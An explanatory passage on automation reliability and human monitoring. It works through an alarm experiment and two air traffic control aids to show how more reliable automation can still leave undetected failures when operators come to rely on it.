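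The alarm experiment by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey is a real example. The least reliable alarm missed 15 malfunctions per student and the most reliable missed 3. By the earlier estimate, students overlooked 30% of the first alarm's misses and 67% of the second's. That leaves about 4.5 undetected malfunctions per student with the worse alarm and 2 with the better one, even though the students' detection rate fell by more than half.

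The calculation treats every undetected failure as equally harmful. In the first row of the table, the more reliable system would do more harm overall if each of its undetected failures were at least about three times as damaging as before. That could happen if people found the remaining failures later, or had lost the skill to recover from them. The number of failures also depends on how much people use the automation. If an operator used it three times as much because of its better record, the 10 failures would become 30, and nearly all of the gain would disappear.

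The same reasoning applies to a choice between the two air traffic control aids. The miss rate with the resolving aid was between 8% and 58%, because it was at least 8 points above another group's rate and 42 points below the rate with the highlighting aid. To leave no more undetected failures than the resolving aid, the highlighting aid would have to fail between 1.7 and 6.3 times less often. It might, because highlighting is the simpler function, but a designer would need both aids' failure rates to know.
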